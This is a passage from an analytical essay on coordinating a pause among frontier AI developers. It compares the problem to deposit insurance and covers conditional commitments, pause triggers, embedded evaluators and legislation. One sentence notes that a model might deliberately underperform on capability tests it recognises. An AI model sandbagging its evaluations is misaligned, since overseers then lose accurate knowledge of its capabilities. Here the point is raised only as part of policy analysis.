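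In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. She might go ahead without her Republican co-author, who had not accepted the changes. Lawmakers who agree that a danger is real can still disagree about who should be in charge of it. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take business away from their own committees.

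The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that official talks on AI resumed in May, after a gap since 2024, so the alarm that began in July cannot have caused them to resume. The alarm may have helped turn those talks into something more definite, but Xi's state visit was already scheduled and gave both governments a reason to announce something.

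By early December, companies had carried out only steps that each could take alone and later reverse. These included real changes, the most useful being METR's freedom to publish. The coordinated limit on pace that Amodei described as his second step was still a proposal. September's shift in belief led rivals to make similar statements within hours, but it did not produce an arrangement that would make it safe for a company to slow down when its rivals might not do the same.

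### What could do the work of deposit insurance

Deposit insurance stops a run by guaranteeing that depositors who wait will be paid, whatever the others do. An equivalent for AI developers would remove the loss of 2 that a developer suffers if it pauses alone. If p is the chance it assigns to its rivals pausing, pausing would then be worth 3p and racing p, so it would pause whenever p was above zero.

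A conditional promise could do much of this. Each company would commit to pausing only when all its main rivals had made the same commitment and inspectors had confirmed that they were keeping it, so no company would pause alone for long. This works only if the gain from racing alone is small. If it is 4, racing is worth 4p against 3p for pausing, and protecting the company that pauses makes no difference. Unlike an insured depositor, who has nothing to gain by running, a developer may have a great deal to gain by breaking a pause, so a pause needs penalties as well as protection.

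Companies or governments could also agree in advance on what would trigger a pause, much as a bank can suspend withdrawals after a set number. Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI says that before any training run it expects to raise capabilities significantly, it now prepares a "safety case" explaining why the run can go ahead and what monitoring it needs. People can settle such conditions calmly, before they know which company will meet them first, so nobody has to prove during a crisis that it is real.

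But nobody can count danger the way a bank counts withdrawals. Test results depend on who designs the tests, and a model might deliberately do worse if it could recognise them. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. If the company being tested decides whether it has crossed the limit, its rivals have little reason to believe the answer.

Verification is therefore the most important part. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams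 of resident examiners, backed by decades of experience.

Bank supervisors also have legal powers, whereas METR can publish what it finds but cannot stop a training run, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Legal powers do not guarantee a fast response, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had them and still acted slowly. Inspectors meant to make a pause credible would have to tell a company's rivals whether it was training a larger model. This is a different job from judging whether a model is safe, and it would reveal the kind of information companies most want to protect.

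Finally, people must already believe a promise when the alarm comes. A promise to pause is easy to make while the danger seems remote, and a company can withdraw it as the danger approaches. Andreasen (2026), in *They Deleted the Brake*, a critic's newsletter, accuses Anthropic of doing this in February 2026, when it removed a promise to stop, seven months before Amodei asked for help slowing the industry down. Her tone is hostile, and a company may have good reasons to revise a commitment its rivals never matched. Still, a rival that remembers the February change has reason to doubt a similar promise now. People trust deposit insurance because a government that can raise taxes guarantees it, and no voluntary pledge has comparable backing.

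The law could put some pressure on AI developers. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments such as the accord can influence what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies. SB 813, a bill that California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have rewarded developers rather than punished them, by giving them some protection in lawsuits if state-approved private bodies certified their models. That protection would change a developer's choice only if the developer took the threat of lawsuits seriously.

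The Leadership Now Project, a business group, has urged Congress to make companies report incidents and to let the government halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. The power to halt deployment would come closest to deposit insurance, since developers would know before the next incident that someone could act on it. But deposit insurance seldom has to pay out, because the promise alone keeps most depositors from running, whereas a pause protects people only if developers carry it out and accept the losses. No single government can tax or fine developers in both the United States and China, so an agreement between the two would have to depend on what each could check and how little each would gain by breaking it.
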